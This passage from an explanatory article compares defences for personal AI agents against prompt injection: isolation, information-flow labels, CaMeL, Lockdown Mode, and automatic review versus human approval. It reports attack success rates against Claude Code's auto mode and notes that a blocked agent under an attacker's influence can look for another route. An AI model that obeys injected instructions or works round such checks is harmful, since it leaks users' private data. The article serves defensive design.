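Grok Bot, the agent that posted Shane Mac's bank balances, has comparable features. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the bot's Auto Review examines each action before it runs, and text in an email or on a web page doesn't count as a request from the user. Users can write up to 20 rules that allow an action automatically and up to 20 that require the bot to ask first. If both kinds match, the bot asks.

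| | Muse | dots | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | One virtual machine per user | One cloud computer per dot | One cloud computer shared by all of a user's bots |
| Sign-ins | Stand-in tokens, with the real ones outside the cell | Secure sign-ins, including through a password manager | A vault fills in passwords without showing them to the model |
| Check before acting | Sentinel | Auto-review | Auto Review |
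| Example of user control | Read-only or sending access to mail | Custom Rules | Custom Rules |

The first row matters most after a leak like Mac's. xAI tells users not to treat separate bots as a security boundary. Giving each dot its own computer avoids that problem, but only if the user doesn't connect two dots to the same accounts.

Rules in plain language are easy to write, but a model has to interpret them. Given a rule to "ask first before sending any external email", the model must decide whether a calendar invitation to a client counts. If the runtime has no command for sending email, the model has no such rule to interpret. xAI itself describes Auto Review as a complement to least privilege, not a replacement for it.

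Grok Bot treats unattended work more cautiously. Email from a scheduled run, or from work that an incoming message started, waits as a draft until the user presses Send. If background work needs approval for some other action, the request expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't happen. Requests made while the user is asleep will therefore usually lapse, leaving the job unfinished.

### Labels that follow the data

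Information-flow control tries to replace some of these judgements with fixed rules. The runtime labels each piece of data with its origin and its permitted readers, and the labels stay with the data as the agent copies and combines it. Before the agent acts, the runtime checks the labels against a policy.

A simple version gives every piece of data x an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers R(x). When the agent combines a and b, the result is untrusted if either part was, and

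R(a, b) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

so only people who could read both parts may read the result. If the flatmate may see the electricity bill and the user's partner may see the calendar, a message that mixes the two can go only to the user.

To send a message m to an address r, two conditions must hold:

- r came from a trusted source
- r ∈ R(m)

These conditions would stop the hypothetical attack in which a web page plants a false address for the user's accountant. The address fails the first condition because it came from an untrusted page. This holds even if the message looks normal and the model treats the false note as true, provided the note kept its label in memory.

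The best-known design for agents is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). CaMeL uses two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted content, for instance to pick out a date from an email, but can't use any tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks the policy before each tool request.

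An email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email. The email could still supply a false value, such as a thief's address. To catch this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source, a record that Hardy's compiler lacked.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work in email, calendars, banking, travel and Slack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, against 84% for an undefended agent, and processed nearly three times as much text. The guarantee covers only the actions that the policy governs, so an email containing injected instructions could still make a summary misleading. If the policy wrongly permits an action, CaMeL will allow it.

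Willison called CaMeL "a promising new direction" in April 2025. The design suits requests with predictable steps, such as sending a known document to a known person. It is harder to use for a request like "deal with whatever came in overnight", because the planning model has to plan without reading what came in. FIDES, a Microsoft system from May 2025, eases this problem by storing untrusted content in variables. The planning model can't see the content but can get answers to narrow questions about it. Someone also has to write the policies. A personal agent's user is unlikely to specify who may read each of 10,000 emails, and if the agent asks whenever it is unsure, the user has to click through approvals again.

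More recent systems apply the idea to particular parts of an agent. OpenClaw labels memories by origin, and INTACT labels parts of web pages. Tether extends tracking to ordinary programs started from a shell, where a plan written in advance gives less control. Its policy engine also has a machine-checked proof, which can show that the engine follows its rules but not that the rules match what a particular user wants.

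### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a blunter, optional setting that needs no labels. It blocks the routes an injected instruction could use to send private data out. OpenAI announced it for business and institutional accounts in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and extended it to personal accounts in June.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't learn anything from the addresses ChatGPT opens. ChatGPT also can't show images from the web, which closes the route that EchoLeak used in Copilot. Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research, which ShadowLeak targeted, and Agent Mode. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when these conflict with its protections.

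OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting's limits. Injections can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Memory works as before, so a false memory could survive. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents every leak, because enabled apps and unforeseen combinations may still allow one.

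A useful test for any outlet, from the guidance for workplace administrators, is whether an attacker could see the result of the action. Only the user can see a note saved in a private folder, but editing a document that outsiders can open may expose the data even if the agent sends no message. The answer depends on the sharing settings at the time, so a safe outlet can become unsafe when someone shares the folder.

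Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed limits rather than another model's judgement. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is "not meant for everyone" and that it removes some functionality. The loss would be severe for a personal agent, which couldn't check whether a train is running or change the ticket without access to live services.

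### Approval fatigue

Most products therefore leave the outlets open and ask the user to approve risky actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of these requests, according to the company's records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention.

The 93% figure doesn't prove that by itself, since most requests may have deserved approval. A controlled study published in August 2026 is better evidence. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

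Out of 1,000 such commands, people would let through 864 and auto mode would let through 110. That is a large improvement, but 110 is still a lot. The testers may also have had less at stake than people working on their own files. In Anthropic's figures from real use, serious unintended harm was also less common in auto mode, occurring in 2.4% of sessions compared with 6.3% of manually approved sessions. But people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, so auto mode's check may not account for the whole difference.

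When auto mode blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer route or ask the user, and repeated blocks return the session to manual approval, according to 9to5Mac. Looking for another route lets the agent continue working, but it also gives an agent under an attacker's influence another chance to carry out the attack.

Isolation can reduce fatigue too. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder and blocked the network by default, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't do much harm. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. With Cowork's virtual machine, any failure during startup made the whole product unusable, until Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside it. Companies' own security software also couldn't monitor what was happening inside the virtual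 machine.

### From code to inboxes and calendars

Trajectory Labs' 720 failed injection attempts against auto mode came from only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, as many as about 4% of scenarios could still be vulnerable at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%). *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported that the later, targeted web-page attack on Claude Code succeeded 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

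All of these results concern coding agents, but they matter to other users because the same kind of check now reviews work well beyond programming. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Some of the evidence from coding agents should also apply to office agents. People get tired of approval prompts whatever they are about, and a check that detects an attempt to upload a password file should detect it in an office agent too. An injection in an email is also similar to one in a code library's instructions.

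Harm in an inbox is often harder to recognise. The testers' command was obviously dangerous, but an email with false bank details looks like any other invoice. A check could have stopped the message to three lawyers only if it had information that the lawyers were competing for the work. A request to delete a meeting looks the same whether the meeting is a forgotten reminder or a job interview.

Programmers also find mistakes easier to reverse, since they usually keep earlier versions of their files and can test code before anyone uses it.

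Human review might work better for email than for code, though. Anthropic points out that office workers can't be expected to judge a shell command, but most people can read a three-line email and notice that it is going to the wrong person. The 13.6% figure could be too pessimistic for email if reviewers have only a few drafts to read and the screen shows everything that will be sent. A study that planted one bad draft among a day's ordinary email would be more informative than another test on programmers.

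### Removing capabilities or checking them

Willison thinks users should avoid the lethal trifecta by removing one of its three parts. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he worries about the remaining 11%, and he worries more about injection than about accidents. After the August results, he said he was more inclined to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

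Developers reply that each layer only has to stop some of what the others miss. Suppose an injection fools the model 1% of the time and a separate check misses 11% of the resulting actions. If the failures were independent, about one attack in 900 would get through. Anthropic says defences should overlap for this reason, and argues that refusing to deploy useful agents has growing downsides. OpenAI says it similarly combines sandboxing, auto-review, separate identities for agents and monitoring for the persistent agents it runs internally.

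The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently. If the model and the check are both language models, a story that works on one may well work on the other, and attackers can test their stories in advance. Layers of different kinds, such as a trained model and a network rule that no text can change, are more likely to fail separately.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort into containment, and Willison doesn't object to classifiers as an extra layer. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes a similar compromise at Microsoft, where human review limited an agent's autonomy and permanent credentials increased its risk, so the developers moved control into the runtime. The two sides still disagree about the default. Willison would keep the dangerous combination off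 unless someone can make it safe, whereas the companies ship it turned on and offer stricter settings to people who ask for them.

A third view is that agents should prepare work and leave people to send it. The agent still does the research and writing, which take most of the time, but not the sending, where most of the harm to other people occurs. This approach has the same weaknesses as draft-only email, and it also doesn't work for jobs that need several exchanges overnight.

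The evidence favours hard limits for irreversible actions and automatic checks for the rest. No published result shows a model-based check withstanding attackers who keep adapting, and the targeted attack on auto mode is a reason for caution. But blocks on outgoing data have also failed, through approved domains and misclassified requests, so fixed rules need as much testing as classifiers.

### One set of limits for all five capabilities

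Suppose a self-employed translator has an agent with all five capabilities. She wants it to work overnight but not to send anything she would have to explain to a client. Suppose also that the runtime enforces the limits below, though not every product offers all of them today.

| Capability | Limit | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that came from outside content stay out of later sessions until she confirms them | The agent doesn't learn a client's new address from an email by itself |
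| Browser | A separate browser, signed out by default, that opens only search results and addresses she has supplied | It can't change a booking overnight or follow a link from one page to the next |
| Files | One work folder, where the agent can edit but not delete, with backups it can't reach | She has to copy other documents in and clear out old ones |
| Calendar and scheduled work | It can edit entries that have no guests, and scheduled runs can't change their own instructions | She has to move client meetings herself |
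| Email and messaging | It can read and draft but not send, and password resets go to another mailbox | Replies wait until she is awake, and she fetches sign-in codes herself |

Anthropic already offers a no-delete option for folders in Cowork. This limit restricts office work unusually little, because most of that work involves creating and changing files, and deleting them can wait. Users still need backups, because an agent that can't delete a file can still overwrite it.

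While she sleeps, the agent can read new mail, look up terms, prepare translations in the work folder and draft replies. If it leaves 12 drafts and she spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes six minutes. She loses more when timing matters. A client who offers a rush job at 2 am may have hired someone else by breakfast. She could let the agent send one fixed reply that the model cannot alter, saying she will answer in the morning.

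These limits close two of the three outlets counted earlier, email and calendar invitations, and the signed-out browser is no longer a store. That reduces the 75 paths for theft to 20 (5 entry points × 4 stores × 1 outlet). All 20 use the browser as the outlet, since search terms can still carry private data out. Restricting overnight browsing to cached pages, as Lockdown Mode does, would close most of these paths, but the agent would miss changes to train times and prices.

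The limits wouldn't catch a misleading summary or a wrong figure in a draft that she skims. They also wouldn't help against a flaw like the ones NebuSec found, which gave the attacker control of the system that enforces the limits. If she finds them too restrictive, she should probably relax the browser and calendar limits one job at a time but keep the ban on sending, because a bad email reaches a client, while a lost booking mostly costs her money.
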